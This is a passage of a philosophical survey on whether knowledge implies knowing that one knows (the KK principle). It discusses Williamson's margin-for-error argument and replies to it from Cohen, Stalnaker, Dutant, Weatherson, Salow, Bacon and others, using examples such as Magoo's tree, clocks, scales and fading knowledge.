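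Égré also sketches a system with a single "know", in which the margin principle covers claims about the world but not claims about one's own knowledge. This restriction wouldn't stop Williamson's derivation. "The tree is not 4 inches tall" is a claim about the world, however Magoo came to know it, so if he knows the principle he can still infer that it is not 5 inches tall, and so on. To stop the derivation, the restriction has to depend on how Magoo knows something, not only on what he knows.

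### Before and after the look

Cohen (2021), in *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection*, had earlier argued that Williamson leaves out the act of looking. Magoo knows some things before he looks and others afterwards, and Williamson's derivation uses "knows" without distinguishing between them. In Cohen's example, Ann looks at the unmarked clock at 12:17 with a margin of one minute and learns that the minute hand is somewhere from 16 to 18. She has no beliefs yet about her own margin. Then her optometrist tells her that, in the look she has just taken, she couldn't reliably distinguish positions a tenth of a minute apart.

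Ann knows by looking that the hand is not at 15.9, and by KK she knows that she knows it. From what the optometrist told her, she can infer that it isn't at 16, and by the same reasoning that it isn't at 18. This leaves the positions from 16.1 to 17.9, if we count in tenths.

She has to stop there, because the optometrist was talking only about what she can know by looking, and she has now relied on more than that. For all Ann knows, the hand is at 16.1. If it were, she would know that it is not at 16 even though it is only a tenth of a minute away. Williamson's margin principle doesn't allow that, but Cohen sees nothing wrong with it, because Ann didn't find out by eye that the hand is not at 16.

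The result depends on how much Ann knows about her margin. If the optometrist had told her that it was a full minute, using the rule once would have left 17 as the only possibility, just as the postal clerk could have worked out a parcel's exact weight by subtraction. Cohen avoids this by pointing out that Ann may be unsure how large her margin was on that occasion, and so uses a tenth of a minute. This assumption is sensible, but it means that letting the agent use her margin once is harmless only if she doesn't know the margin too well.

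Cohen thinks the real conflict is between inexact observation and a different principle, which he calls dynamic introspection. According to this principle, if an experience would give Ann a piece of knowledge, she knows beforehand that it would. Suppose she is about to have an experience that will teach her that the hand is from 16 to 18, and nothing stronger. By dynamic introspection, she knows in advance that it will teach her this, and so that she will then know the hand is not at 15. She also knows in advance that if she knows this after such a look, the hand is not at 16. She therefore knows in advance that the hand will not be at 16 after this experience, which is more than the experience was supposed to teach her.

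This argument doesn't use KK. It does use Ann's knowledge of her margin, but only what she knows before looking. Cohen gives up dynamic introspection for an independent reason. Someone with reliable eyes can come to know by looking that there is a tree in front of him, even if he doesn't know beforehand that his eyes are reliable. Cohen also gives a model in which KK holds before and after the look. In it, Ann learns different things from the same experience depending on where the hand really is. If the hand is at 17, she learns that it is from 16 to 18, but if it is at 16, she learns only that it is from 15 to 18.

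Baltag and van Benthem also treat looking as an event that changes what one knows, but they reject the margin principle even for knowledge gained by looking. Suppose that the 666-inch tree looks 665 inches tall to Magoo, who knows that his margin is 25 inches. He concludes that it is from 640 to 690 inches tall, so he knows that it isn't 691, although 691 is only 25 inches from the true height. They accuse Williamson of a "Centering Fallacy", the assumption that the true height must be at the centre of the range Magoo is left with.

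The same thing happens with a bathroom scale that may be off by up to 0.1 kg. If it shows 82 kg, its owner knows that she weighs from 81.9 to 82.1 kg. If she weighs 81.9 kg, she knows that she doesn't weigh 81.8 kg, which is only 0.1 kg away. A margin principle for scales would imply that anyone who satisfies KK and uses such a scale would conclude that she has no weight.

A margin may also not limit what someone can find out by looking several times. Baltag and van Benthem give Magoo photographs of trees, all taken from the same distance. He sees no difference between a 665-inch tree and a 666-inch tree. But when he compares each with a 640-inch tree, he can tell them apart, because he doesn't see the 25-inch difference for the first but does see the 26-inch difference for the second.

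They do let Magoo know something about his limits. In terms of trees, he can know that if he could tell in a side-by-side comparison that this tree differs from a 640-inch one, then this tree isn't 641 inches tall. Knowing this doesn't conflict with KK, and it's one answer to Dutant's worry that a Magoo who satisfies KK couldn't even know that his margin is at least a tenth of an inch.

### Widening the premise again

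Williamson could try to justify line 6 with a premise about a wider range of knowledge: Magoo knows that if the tree is i+1 inches tall, he does not know, *by looking or by reflecting on what he knows by looking*, that it is not i inches tall. The premise would still allow Magoo to know the height by measuring the tree, and it would restore the contradiction with KK.

Sharon and Spectre reply that nothing supports this. Williamson justifies his premise by pointing to the limits of Magoo's eyesight, which are limits on what Magoo can know by looking. They note that Williamson himself allows the margin to vary with the basis of the knowledge, so it may differ between seeing an event and hearing it. Williamson doesn't explain why the margin should stay the same when Magoo starts to reason, so for all he has told us, it might shrink. If reflecting once gives Magoo half an inch, reflecting again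 a quarter, and so on, his total gain will never reach an inch. To rule this out, Williamson has to show that the margin doesn't shrink, and that Magoo can know that it doesn't.

Sharon and Spectre also argue that premises of this kind cause trouble without KK. Suppose Magoo knows that whenever he *believes*, by looking or reflecting, that the tree is not i inches tall, it is not i+1 inches tall. He believes that the tree is not 12 inches tall. He writes down each belief as he forms it, so he always knows what he believes. He can then infer that the tree is not 13 inches tall, or 14, and so on up to 10,000, although he knows that its height lies somewhere in that range. This contradiction doesn't depend on KK, so they suspect that "by looking or reflecting" causes the problem in Williamson's argument too.

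This comparison is not convincing. Nobody should accept the premise about belief, even if it covers only beliefs formed by looking, because people can believe that a tree is not 645 inches tall when it is 646, or even when it is 645. The premise about knowledge is plausible because knowing takes more than believing. Their point about the missing support is much better.

### Does an inference inherit a margin?

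An obvious source of support for Williamson is his view that knowledge requires safe belief, meaning a belief that could not easily have been false in closely similar cases. His 1992 article also claims that most of our knowledge is inexact and that we know it to be so. If what Magoo infers from a look is inexact, it should have a margin too.

Cohen replies that even if every piece of knowledge has some margin, it doesn't follow that all pieces have the same one. For a clock seen from a distance, the similar cases are those in which the hand is a little further round. It is much harder to say which cases are similar when someone has inferred something, remembered it, or heard it from someone else. One could try to construct an argument with a different margin at each step, but Williamson hasn't done so.

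Cohen's 2021 paper also has an example in which an inference from an inexact look gives exact knowledge. Ann sees that the hand is not at 00. Then an Oracle who always tells the truth informs her that it is not from 1 to 16 or from 18 to 59. She concludes that it is at 17.

Cohen is right about Ann, but Magoo's situation is different. If the hand had been at 16, the Oracle would have told Ann something else, so her conclusion depends on where the hand is. Magoo's thoughts about his eyesight would be the same however tall the tree was, and all his information about this tree came through his eyes. So it would be surprising if he could detect smaller differences in its height by thinking about his eyesight than by looking at the tree.

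If the premises of a valid inference are true in every similar case, so is the conclusion. A belief inferred from safe beliefs is therefore safe over the same range of cases, and the inference neither reduces the margin nor adds to it. This counts against Kim's solution. Suppose that the tree is 666 inches tall, Magoo's margin is 20 inches, and a 646-inch tree still counts as a similar case. He infers that the tree is not 646 inches tall. In that similar case his conclusion is false, so one of his premises must be false there too. His premise about his eyesight is true. The false one is "I know just by looking that the tree is not 645 inches tall", because he wouldn't know that if the tree were 646. If he would still believe it, his belief that he knows is not safe, and the problem is already in line 2, where he uses KK.

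Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, would object to the appeal to similar cases. She argues that Williamson's reasons for margin principles fail when the quantity has the same value in all close cases. A tree's height might be such a quantity, since a tree that is 666 inches tall could hardly have been 646 inches tall this afternoon. But Magoo could easily have been looking at a shorter tree, and it seems reasonable to count that as a similar case.

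The argument from safety is thus a serious objection to KK, but it is no longer the argument that Sharon and Spectre attacked. It assumes that the margin principle is true of what Magoo knows by looking, but not that he knows the principle. It also assumes that his beliefs about his own knowledge must be safe to count as knowledge.

A defender of KK could answer that Magoo would not have the same belief about himself if the tree were 646 inches tall, because what he takes himself to know always matches what he does know. Égré thinks something like this is likely. But if the heights Magoo can exclude depend only on the true height, as in Williamson's model, then they change with every inch. His beliefs about what he knows would have to change with every inch too, and his eyesight is too poor for that. This is less of a problem for Baltag and van Benthem, because on their view the heights he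 can exclude depend on how tall the tree looks to him.

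## The observer who gives a best guess: reasons to deny that the margin is known, and an argument from not knowing it exactly

The dialogue in which Stalnaker denies that Magoo knows his margin is part of a dispute about conversation. On Stalnaker's theory, speakers keep track of what they jointly presuppose, or take for granted, and a successful assertion adds something to it. The theory runs into trouble if someone can presuppose something without presupposing that she presupposes it. In 2009 John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor argued, by adapting Williamson's argument, that this can happen.

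*Context, Content, and Epistemic Transparency* (Almotahari and Glick 2011) sets out Hawthorne and Magidor's version in detail. Someone studies a distant tree with only eyesight and reflection to go on. Hawthorne and Magidor hold that if she is reflective and rational, she presupposes that if the tree is N centimetres tall, she does not presuppose that it is less than N+1 centimetres tall. Suppose she presupposes that the tree is less than 301 centimetres tall, and also presupposes that she presupposes this. She then has to conclude that it isn't 300, so it is less than 300, so it isn't 299, and so on until she concludes that it has no height at all.

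Almotahari and Glick reject the premise. They say a rational person can be wrong about which heights her visual evidence rules out, and that avoiding this mistake takes skill at judging trees, not rationality. This is a fair point about presupposing, but it doesn't help a defender of KK much, because someone who wrongly thinks her eyes have ruled out a height doesn't thereby know that the tree isn't that tall. Stalnaker's own reply, published in *Mind* in 2009, applies to knowledge too. He imagines an interview with a person looking at a tree, which Andrew Bacon has retold with specific numbers.

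### A guess of 200 centimetres

Magoo looks at the tree, and his best guess is that it is 200 centimetres tall. He knows that such guesses are reliable to within 100 centimetres, so he knows that the tree is between 100 and 300 centimetres tall. Suppose that he knows nothing more precise. He also knows what he guessed and how reliable his guesses are, so he can work out that he knows this much, and KK looks harmless.

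An interviewer can now ask Magoo, for each instance of the margin principle, whether he knows that if the tree is i+1 centimetres tall, he does not know that it is not i centimetres tall. Most instances are easy. Magoo knows that he hasn't excluded 150, so he knows that the instance about 150 and 151 is true, however tall the tree is. He also knows the instance about 40 and 41, because he knows that the tree isn't 41 centimetres tall, and Williamson's weak "if" makes a conditional true whenever its antecedent is false.

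The exception is the instance about 99 and 100: if the tree is 100 centimetres tall, Magoo does not know that it is not 99. He knows that he knows that it is not 99, and for all he knows, the tree is 100 centimetres tall. So he does not know this instance, because for all he knows it is false.

He would still be right to bet heavily on it. The instance is false only if the tree is exactly 100 centimetres tall, which means that his guess was off by the full 100. If he regards all 201 heights in his range as equally likely, the probability of this is 1 in 201, and it is lower still if large errors are rarer than small ones. Since he is sure of every other instance, the whole margin principle is false only in this case. Magoo should therefore be more than 99% confident of the principle, even though he doesn't know it.

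This partly explains why the known-margin premise seems so secure. People who hear Williamson's story notice, correctly, that Magoo would be very surprised to find any instance false. But on Williamson's own view, high probability doesn't amount to knowledge.

The interview also makes Magoo's ignorance much less strange. Earlier it seemed odd that a man with poor eyes should have to leave open that he had just distinguished a tree from one an inch shorter. In the interview he does not leave that open. If the tree is 100 centimetres tall, his guess of 200 is as far off as his guesses ever get. He can then exclude 99 only because the guess would have been even further off, not because he saw any difference between 99 and 100.

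Magoo can agree that if the tree *had been* 100 centimetres tall, he would not have known that it wasn't 99, since he would probably have guessed something near 100. Long experience of his own eyesight supports this. But Williamson's derivation requires him to know a different conditional, that if the tree *is* 100 centimetres tall, he does not know that it isn't 99. When Magoo considers this second conditional, he has already guessed 200 and has to hold that guess fixed.

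### Heights and estimates

In the interview, Magoo's guess settles what he knows, whereas in Williamson's models the height of the tree does. His guess can vary while the tree stays the same, and Williamson's description of the tree leaves it out.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern had already built this difference into a model of perception. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern 2018; preliminary version 2004) describes a robot that tastes coffee. Its sensor reads 0 for up to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on, but it may respond as if the cup held up to 4 grains more or fewer. The robot reports that two cups are equally sweet if their readings differ by no more than one, since a single cup could have produced both readings.

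If this robot is given cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains, their readings are always 0, 1 and 2, even with the unsteadiness. The robot reports that the cups with 5 and 15 grains are equally sweet, as are those with 15 and 25, but that the cup with 25 grains is sweeter than the cup with 5. Its reports have the same structure as the line of people in which no two neighbours look different in height. The underlying readings don't have that structure, because "has the same reading as" is transitive.

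Halpern takes a situation to be the sugar in the cup together with the state of the robot, and the robot cannot tell two situations apart when its own state is the same in both. On this view, facts about which cups an agent can tell apart do not show that accessibility between situations is intransitive. Williamson himself called this inference non-trivial.

Dutant applies the idea to Magoo. Suppose that his estimate of a tree's height is never off by more than an inch. The possible combinations of height and estimate then form a grid, of which this is a part:

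| | 98 inches | 99 inches | 100 inches | 101 inches | 102 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimate 101** | | | possible | possible | possible |
| **Estimate 100** | | possible | possible | possible | |
| **Estimate 99** | possible | possible | possible | | |

One situation is accessible from another just in case both are in the same row, because Magoo's estimate is the same in both. The rows are separate blocks, like Zoe's situations in the farmyard, so KK holds throughout the grid. If Magoo estimates the tree at 100 inches, he knows in each of the three situations in that row that the tree is from 99 to 101 inches tall.

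Williamson's margin principle is false in some of these situations. Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates it at 101. The row for that estimate runs from 100 to 102, so he knows that the tree is not 99 inches tall, although it is only one inch taller than 99. When he estimates a 100-inch tree at exactly 100, the principle is true of him, but he can't know this. For all he knows, the tree is 99 inches tall, in which case the principle is false because he knows that the tree is not 98.

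Bacon's Magoo fits the same grid, with 100 centimetres in place of an inch. The grid also improves on the earlier case in which Magoo sorted heights into fixed 200-inch bands, because the range of heights left open moves with his estimate and no boundary sits at a particular height.

Magoo's knowledge in the grid is still inexact and still has a margin. Dutant states this as a revised requirement: if Magoo *estimates* that the tree is i+1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall. This is true in every situation, and Magoo knows it, but he cannot use it to complete Williamson's derivation. Suppose he knows, and knows that he knows, that the tree is not 99 inches tall. With the revised requirement, he can conclude something about himself, that he has not estimated the tree at 100 inches, but he cannot conclude that the tree isn't 100 inches tall.

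Dutant contrasts his view with Williamson's using two claims. The first is that if the tree is 100 inches tall, Magoo knows that it isn't 99, and the second is that if the tree is 100 inches tall, he doesn't know this. In a model with a single situation for each height, one of the two must be true, and Williamson picks the second because Magoo's eyesight isn't superhuman. If Magoo's estimate can vary for a given height, neither claim holds in general. His poor eyesight implies only that he *might* fail to know that a 100-inch tree isn't 99 inches tall.

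Dutant gives two further reasons for preferring the revised requirement. If Magoo had Williamson's margin of one inch at every height, he could know that the tree is from 99 to 101 inches tall only if it was exactly 100. A friend who learned what Magoo knew could therefore work out the exact height, although Magoo couldn't. Dutant sees no reason why a person's state of knowledge should always contain information hidden from her. In the grid, the friend learns only that the tree is from 99 to 101 inches tall.

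His other reason concerns how Magoo learns about himself. Suppose Magoo estimates the tree at 99 inches. For all he knows, it is 100 inches tall, and if it were, he might be estimating it at 100. Williamson's model in effect has him conclude that, for all he knows, he *is* estimating it at 100, which is a bad inference for anyone aware of his own estimate.

On the grid model, Magoo knows something about the tree only if he could not have made his actual estimate if that thing were false. This standard is demanding, since a mad scientist could presumably get him to estimate 100 inches when there was no tree at all. Dutant replies that some possibilities are too remote to count, but leaves open how to make this precise. The one-inch limit then has to separate the errors that count from those that don't, and it isn't obvious that real errors have such a limit.

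### Misjudging one's own estimate

An opponent of KK could also ask why Magoo should be so good at detecting his own estimates. If an estimate is an experience, such as how tall the tree looks to him, he may be slightly wrong about it, just as he may be slightly wrong about the tree. Dutant agrees, so he adds estimates of estimates to the model.

Suppose Magoo can misjudge his own estimate by an inch. The tree looks 100 inches tall to him, so he knows that it is not 98 inches tall. He correctly believes that he is estimating it at 100, but he could have believed this when the tree looked 99 inches tall to him. In that case he would not have known that it wasn't 98, because a tree that looks 99 inches tall to him may be 98. So he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall without knowing that he knows it. This is because he can misjudge his estimate, whether or not he has noticed that he can.

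KK thus holds between one level and the next only if Magoo's judgement about the lower level is perfect. Halpern's model is the special case in which nobody misjudges his own state. Dutant criticises the model for this, since people often have only partial information about their own states. But Halpern himself describes perfect introspection as a strong requirement built into his definitions, and says that very little of his treatment of vagueness depends on it.

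Dutant also sketches a view he finds attractive, on which the levels eventually merge. Magoo can tell his estimate of the tree's height from his estimate of that estimate, and he makes mistakes about both. But from some level on, a single mental state may serve as all the further estimates, so he can't have one without the others. KK then fails at the lower levels and holds from that level up. If a height is close to the true one, Magoo is likely to know that the tree isn't that tall without knowing that he knows. But he knows at every level that the tree's height isn't zero.

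In Williamson's model, there is a limit to how often Magoo can truly add "I know that" to a claim about a height far from the true one. On this view there is no such limit, but Magoo is still not infallible about himself. The view also makes KK depend on how a particular mind works, which will disappoint anyone who hoped it was a general principle about knowledge.

### The scientist who has measured his own error

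One objection to the interview is that Magoo has improbably exact knowledge of his own powers in it. A scientist who has measured his own error might know that his guesses are good to within 100 centimetres. An ordinary person who looks at a tree has run no such tests. The objection matters beyond the dispute about conversation. When Hawthorne and Magidor (2010) answered Stalnaker in *Mind*, they paid special attention to an argument of his that whoever presupposes something also presupposes that she does, and noted that if it succeeded, it could also form the basis of a defence of KK. (Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, have since attacked the principle without using any margin.)

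The objection has limited force, because Magoo doesn't have to know the exact size of his typical error to know that the tree is from 100 to 300 centimetres tall. He only needs to know an upper limit, which can be generous. Denying the known-margin premise doesn't depend on exactness either. By the proof about the edge, anyone who satisfies KK and closure fails to know some instance of the margin principle, whether or not he can say which one. Exact self-knowledge only lets Magoo identify that instance as the one about 99 and 100.

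The objection does weaken the interview as a reason to believe KK. Magoo could work out that he knew that the tree wasn't 99 centimetres tall, because he knew his guess and his reliability. Someone with only a rough idea of his reliability can't work this out for heights near the edge. The interview therefore gives no reason to think that, when he knows something about those heights, he knows that he knows it.

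Dutant took Williamson's argument to imply that no possible agent could combine KK with any inexact knowledge. If the scientist really satisfies KK while knowing inexactly, anyone who contrasts the observer with the scientist must give up that claim, since even one such scientist would refute it. So it matters whether measuring one's error is enough to secure KK.

De Florio and Fano (2020), in *Williamson On the Margins of Knowledge*, argue that Williamson's derivation fails in science. They think that an ordinary person might not know the limits of her sight, but that an experimenter is supposed to know the error of her measurement. They therefore keep the known-margin premise and look for the fault elsewhere. They say that every measurement has the form "n, plus or minus j", where j is the resolution of the instrument, rather than "the stick is n units long". On their version of the premise,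 the experimenter knows that if the stick is n+j units long, she does not know that it is not n±j. From this and KK they derive that the stick is not j units long. The derivation stops there, because the next step would require her to have excluded a whole range, and she has excluded only a single length.

The chain does stop, but the reason is a problem for them. If "n±j" means that the length lies somewhere from n−j to n+j, then a stick of n+j units is n±j, and she can't know that it isn't, because knowledge is factive. Their premise is then trivial and has nothing to do with the limits of her instrument. They also say that in the most interesting experimental cases it is meaningless to talk of not knowing that the stick is not exactly n units long. I find that hard to believe, since an experimenter who has measured a stick at 50 centimetres plus or minus 1 surely doesn't know that it is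 not 50.4. Dutant's grid is a better way to develop their basic idea, that a statement of what the experimenter knows has to mention her reading and its error.

### Can a bad reading teach what a good one can't?

In the grid, Magoo sometimes learns something from a wrong estimate that he would not have learned from a perfect one. If he estimates a 100-inch tree at 101 inches, he can exclude 99, which he couldn't have done with a correct estimate. Weatherson, in *Margins and Errors*, defends a principle that rules this out.

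Weatherson's example is a digital scale with a margin of 10 grams. The owner can usually know the reading easily, unless the display flickers between 832 and 833. The margin is harder to know, because it changes with time and surroundings and may be much larger than the one printed on the scale. Weatherson supposes that the owner has recently and skilfully calibrated the scale, so that she knows the reading and the margin, knows that she knows them, and so on.

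Now suppose the object weighs 830 grams and the scale reads 832. The owner is justified in believing that the weight is from 822 to 842 grams, and this belief is true. But if the reading had been perfect, she would have known only that the weight was from 820 to 840, and could not have ruled out 821. According to Weatherson's principle, she cannot learn anything from a flawed measurement that she couldn't have learned from a perfect one. So she doesn't know that the weight is above 821, and her justified true belief is not knowledge.

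One might object that surveys violate this principle. Suppose 26% of a population has some feature, and a well-run sample of 500 people gives 28%, with a margin of 4 points. The researcher seems to know that the figure is between 24% and 32%, which she couldn't have learned from a sample that gave 26%. Weatherson answers that a survey measures the people in the sample, and this one measured them correctly. If a scale is slightly off, one has a reason to adjust it, but a small difference between sample and population is no reason to run the survey differently.

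A defender of the grid can reply that the faulty reading teaches the owner something different, not something more. A reading of 832 excludes 821 but leaves 841 open, whereas a reading of 830 excludes 841 but leaves 821 open, and the range is 20 grams wide in both cases. That seems to me a reasonable reply for the defender to make.

Weatherson's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose the scale is off by 9.5 grams, just inside the margin. It could easily have been off by 10.5, and then the owner's belief about the range would have been false, so her actual belief is not safe. The defender can choose a larger margin, one that the scale could not easily exceed when it is working normally, but an error just inside the new margin raises the same problem. The two sides disagree about which cases count as similar. The belief is safe if they are the cases in which the scale works as it normally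 does, but not if they are the cases in which the error is close to the *actual* error.

If the margin is added to the actual error, KK fails even for someone who knows the margin exactly. Salow uses a model of this type, adapted from Williamson, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*. Suppose you count 350 people in a lecture room and know that the margin for such a count is 5. If your count was exactly right, you know that there are from 345 to 355 people. If it was off, you know less, because you could easily have been off by 5 more. For example, if it was off by 5, you know only that there are from 340 to 360 people.

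Suppose the count was right. You know that there are at most 355 people. But for all you know, there are exactly 355, and if there were, your count would be off by 5 and you would know only that there are at most 360. So you do not know that you know that there are at most 355, even though you know your count and your margin, know that you know them, and so on for many iterations.

In this model, the number of people is always at least 5 away from the nearest number you have excluded, so Williamson's margin principle is true in every situation, and you know it. In the grid, by contrast, Magoo knows how far off his estimates can be but doesn't know Williamson's principle. Knowing how far off one's estimates can be is different from knowing how far the truth must be from the nearest number one has excluded. Even the scientist who has measured his own error has measured only how far off his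 estimates are.

Salow grants that his model is controversial and mentions rivals, including one by Stalnaker, on which KK holds. He also gives an example that makes the extra levels of knowledge look less important. After your count, a wholly trustworthy oracle tells you that you did not miscount by any number from 1 to 5. You can now conclude that there are exactly 350 people. You know this at very many levels, so you also know at very many levels that there are at most 355. But the oracle has not excluded any case in which there are more than 355, and would have told you the same thing if there had been 356. Your knowledge that there are at most 355 has gained many levels, but Salow argues that it is no safer or better supported than before. He suggests that reflections like this lend some support to KK, on which the levels never run out.

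### Knowing that one can't find the edge

Bacon also has his own argument against KK, about a person who knows that he doesn't know exactly where his knowledge stops.

Say that Magoo's knowledge stops at n if he knows that the tree is more than n units tall but does not know that it is more than n+1. The units can be as small as one likes. Three steps are enough to show how the argument works, so suppose that Magoo can see that the tree is more than 0 units tall and that it is not more than 3. The premises are:

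- Magoo knows that the tree is more than 0 units tall.
- Magoo knows that he does not know that it is more than 3 units tall. (He knows that it isn't, and that nobody knows a falsehood.)
- For each n, Magoo knows that he does not know that his knowledge stops at n.
- Magoo satisfies the logic S4. In this logic, knowledge is factive and closed and KK holds, and the agent knows all of this.

The argument then runs:

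1. Magoo knows that the tree is more than 0 units tall. By KK, he knows that he knows it.
2. If he also knew that he does not know that it is more than 1 unit tall, he would know that his knowledge stops at 0. He doesn't know that. So there is an accessible situation, B, in which he knows that the tree is more than 1 unit tall.
3. KK holds in B too, because Magoo actually knows that it holds. So in B he knows that he knows that the tree is more than 1 unit tall. And in B he doesn't know where his knowledge stops, because he actually knows that he doesn't. As before, there is a situation C, accessible from B, in which he knows that the tree is more than 2 units tall.
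4. The same reasoning, applied to C, gives a situation D in which he knows that the tree is more than 3 units tall.
5. KK makes accessibility transitive, so D is accessible from Magoo's actual situation. For all he knows, then, he knows that the tree is more than 3 units tall. But he knows that he doesn't know this.

With smaller units, the argument takes more steps but reaches the same conclusion. None of its premises refers to a margin of error, or includes the claim that Magoo confuses neighbouring heights or knows that he does.

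The argument does require KK to hold in the situations that Magoo cannot exclude, as well as in his actual one. If KK is true of him but he doesn't know that it is, the premises are consistent. Suppose that the tree must be 1, 2 or 3 units tall. If it were 3, Magoo could exclude a height of 1 but not a height of 2. If it is 1 or 2, he can't exclude any of the three. Suppose that it is in fact 2, so that his knowledge stops at 0. For all he knows, the tree is 3 units tall and his knowledge stops at 1, so he can't find the point where it stops. He couldn't find it if the tree were 3 units tall either, because a height of 2 would still be open. So he knows that he can't find it. KK is also true of him, because anything he actually knows holds at all three heights, and he would know it at each of them. But KK would fail if the tree were 3 units tall, since he would then know that it is more than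 1 unit tall without knowing that he knows. Step 3 therefore fails, because KK does not hold in B.

A defender of KK who relies on this has to say that KK is true of Magoo although he doesn't know that it is. That is an uncomfortable position for someone who thinks there are good arguments for KK as a principle about all idealised knowers. If the arguments are good, she could explain them to Magoo, and he would then know that KK is true of him.

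Her better option is to deny that Magoo knows that he can't find the edge. In Halpern's model he can find it, because he knows his estimate exactly and every estimate comes with a fixed range. An ordinary observer has no such advantage. The less exactly people know their own powers, the harder it is to believe that they can find the edge, so the complaint that Magoo knows his powers too exactly in the interview supports Bacon's premise.

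The defender doesn't have to claim that they can. She only has to claim that for some n, Magoo can't rule out that he knows that his knowledge stops at n. If knowing something involves believing it, this is implausible, because Magoo has no belief about the exact point and can presumably notice that he has none. But if knowing involves believing, KK was already implausible. In its weaker form, KK says only that he is in a position to know that he knows, and "knows" in Bacon's premise has to become "is in a position to know" as well. For that premise to be true, Magoo would have to know that no amount of reflection on the evidence he already has could show him where his knowledge stops. Perhaps he does know this, but it is a stronger claim than that he can't see a difference of a millionth of an inch.

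## The morning that slowly warms: an argument that needs only a true margin principle

In Bacon's argument, Magoo need not know anything about his margin, but he does know that he can't find the point where his knowledge stops. In the fourth chapter of *Knowledge and its Limits*, Williamson gives an argument in which the agent need not know anything about her own limits. The argument starts with luminosity rather than KK. Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it holds, and he argues that hardly any condition is luminous.

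His example is feeling cold. It looks like a good candidate for a luminous condition, because it is hard to see how someone could feel cold and be unable to tell. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Her feelings change so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument with four premises:

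- At dawn, the woman feels cold.
- At noon, she does not feel cold.
- Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- Margin: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows that she does, and by the margin premise she still feels cold a millisecond later. Then she knows that too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that. If dawn is at six, repeating this step 21.6 million times implies that she still feels cold at noon, but she doesn't. Williamson keeps the margin premise and gives up luminosity.

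As Smithies points out, luminosity and the margin premise together entail that if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next. This is a tolerance principle, the kind of premise that generates the paradox of the heap, and everyone has to reject it. The question is which of the two premises to reject with it.

### From feeling cold to knowing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to any condition that one can gain or lose gradually. Knowing something seems to be such a condition. If knowing isn't luminous, one can know p without being in a position to know that one knows it, so even the weaker form of KK fails.

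Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-Principle, Margins for Error, and Safety*, mentions a case in which knowledge fades. Someone sees Jones running in the park at noon. Just after noon, this is a good enough reason to believe that Jones is in the park. At three o'clock it no longer is, whatever Jones has been doing. Suppose that Lena saw him, that he in fact stays in the park all afternoon, and that she sits at home without a watch, asking herself whether she knows where he is. Steps of a minute are short enough here, and they leave her time to consider the question at each step. The premises are:

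- At noon, Lena knows that Jones is in the park.
- At three, she does not know it.
- KK: if she knows it at a given minute, she knows at that minute that she knows it.
- Margin for second-order knowledge: if she knows at a given minute that she knows it, she still knows it a minute later.

The derivation has the same form as before.

1. At 12:00 Lena knows that Jones is in the park.
2. At 12:00 she knows that she knows it. (From line 1, by KK.)
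3. At 12:01 she knows that Jones is in the park. (From line 2, by the margin premise.)
4. At 12:01 she knows that she knows it. (From line 3, by KK.)

After 180 rounds, she knows at three o'clock that Jones is in the park, which contradicts the description of the case.

This derivation doesn't require Lena to know anything about her margin. The margin premise is a claim about her, and only we use it. She might never have thought about how precisely she can tell when her information has gone stale, or she might wrongly believe that she can tell to the minute. The derivation doesn't use closure either, because she doesn't infer anything. In Williamson's argument about the tree, by contrast, Magoo had to combine what he knew about his eyes with what he knew about his knowledge.

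The contradiction follows without the long chain. Suppose 1:40 is the last minute at which she knows where Jones is. She doesn't know at 1:41, so by the margin premise she doesn't know at 1:40 that she knows, and KK fails.

This may look surprising, because the Magoo who sorted heights into 200-inch bands satisfied both KK and a true margin principle. But that principle only had to be true of him looking at one tree of a fixed height, whereas Lena's has to be true at every minute she lives through. If the same Magoo watched a tree grow from 550 inches to 650, he would know at 599 inches that it was under 600, and know that he knew, but an inch later he would know neither, so the margin premise would be false of him at that step.

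Ramachandran distinguishes the premise about second-order knowledge from a margin for first-order knowledge. In Lena's case, the first-order margin would be that if she knows at a given minute that Jones is in the park, he is in the park a minute later. This is true, since he stays all afternoon. It causes KK no trouble, because Jones's being in the park at 12:01 implies nothing about what Lena knows then, so the chain would stop after one step.

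### Beliefs that could easily have lasted a minute too long

The usual support for the margin premise is that knowledge requires safe belief. In an example of Srinivasan's, you look out of the window and correctly believe that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside showing a picture of rain. You don't know that it is raining, because if the rain had just stopped, you would have had the same belief and been wrong.

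The requirement that belief be safe isn't itself a margin principle, as Berker (2008) emphasises in *Luminosity Regained*. A man can know that a leaf is green even though it would have been brown in a very similar case, because in that case he wouldn't believe that it was green. Only false *belief* in similar cases threatens knowledge. So deriving the margin premise from safety requires connecting what the woman believes at one moment with what she believes at the next.

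If the person believes at one moment that she feels cold, Srinivasan proposes, there is a very similar *possible* case in which she has exactly the feelings she will have a millisecond later and believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan uses this premise instead of the stronger one that the person will actually believe it a millisecond later, because Berker objects that the stronger one is another heap premise, on which the person would still believe at noon that she feels cold. Srinivasan bases the weaker premise on an empirical claim that whoever believes something in one situation is disposed to believe it in very similar ones. For example, someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that there are a lot of marbles in it is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999.

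Srinivasan's premise allows the woman to stop believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. But doing so once is not enough for knowledge if she could easily have stopped believing it a moment too late.

At 1:40 Lena knows that Jones is in the park. Suppose she also believes that she knows it. At 1:41 she no longer knows it, but her situation has hardly changed, so she is disposed to go on believing that she knows. There is then a very similar case in which she believes that she knows and is wrong. Her belief at 1:40 that she knows is therefore not safe, so she doesn't know that she knows. The argument doesn't require her to know that she has this disposition.

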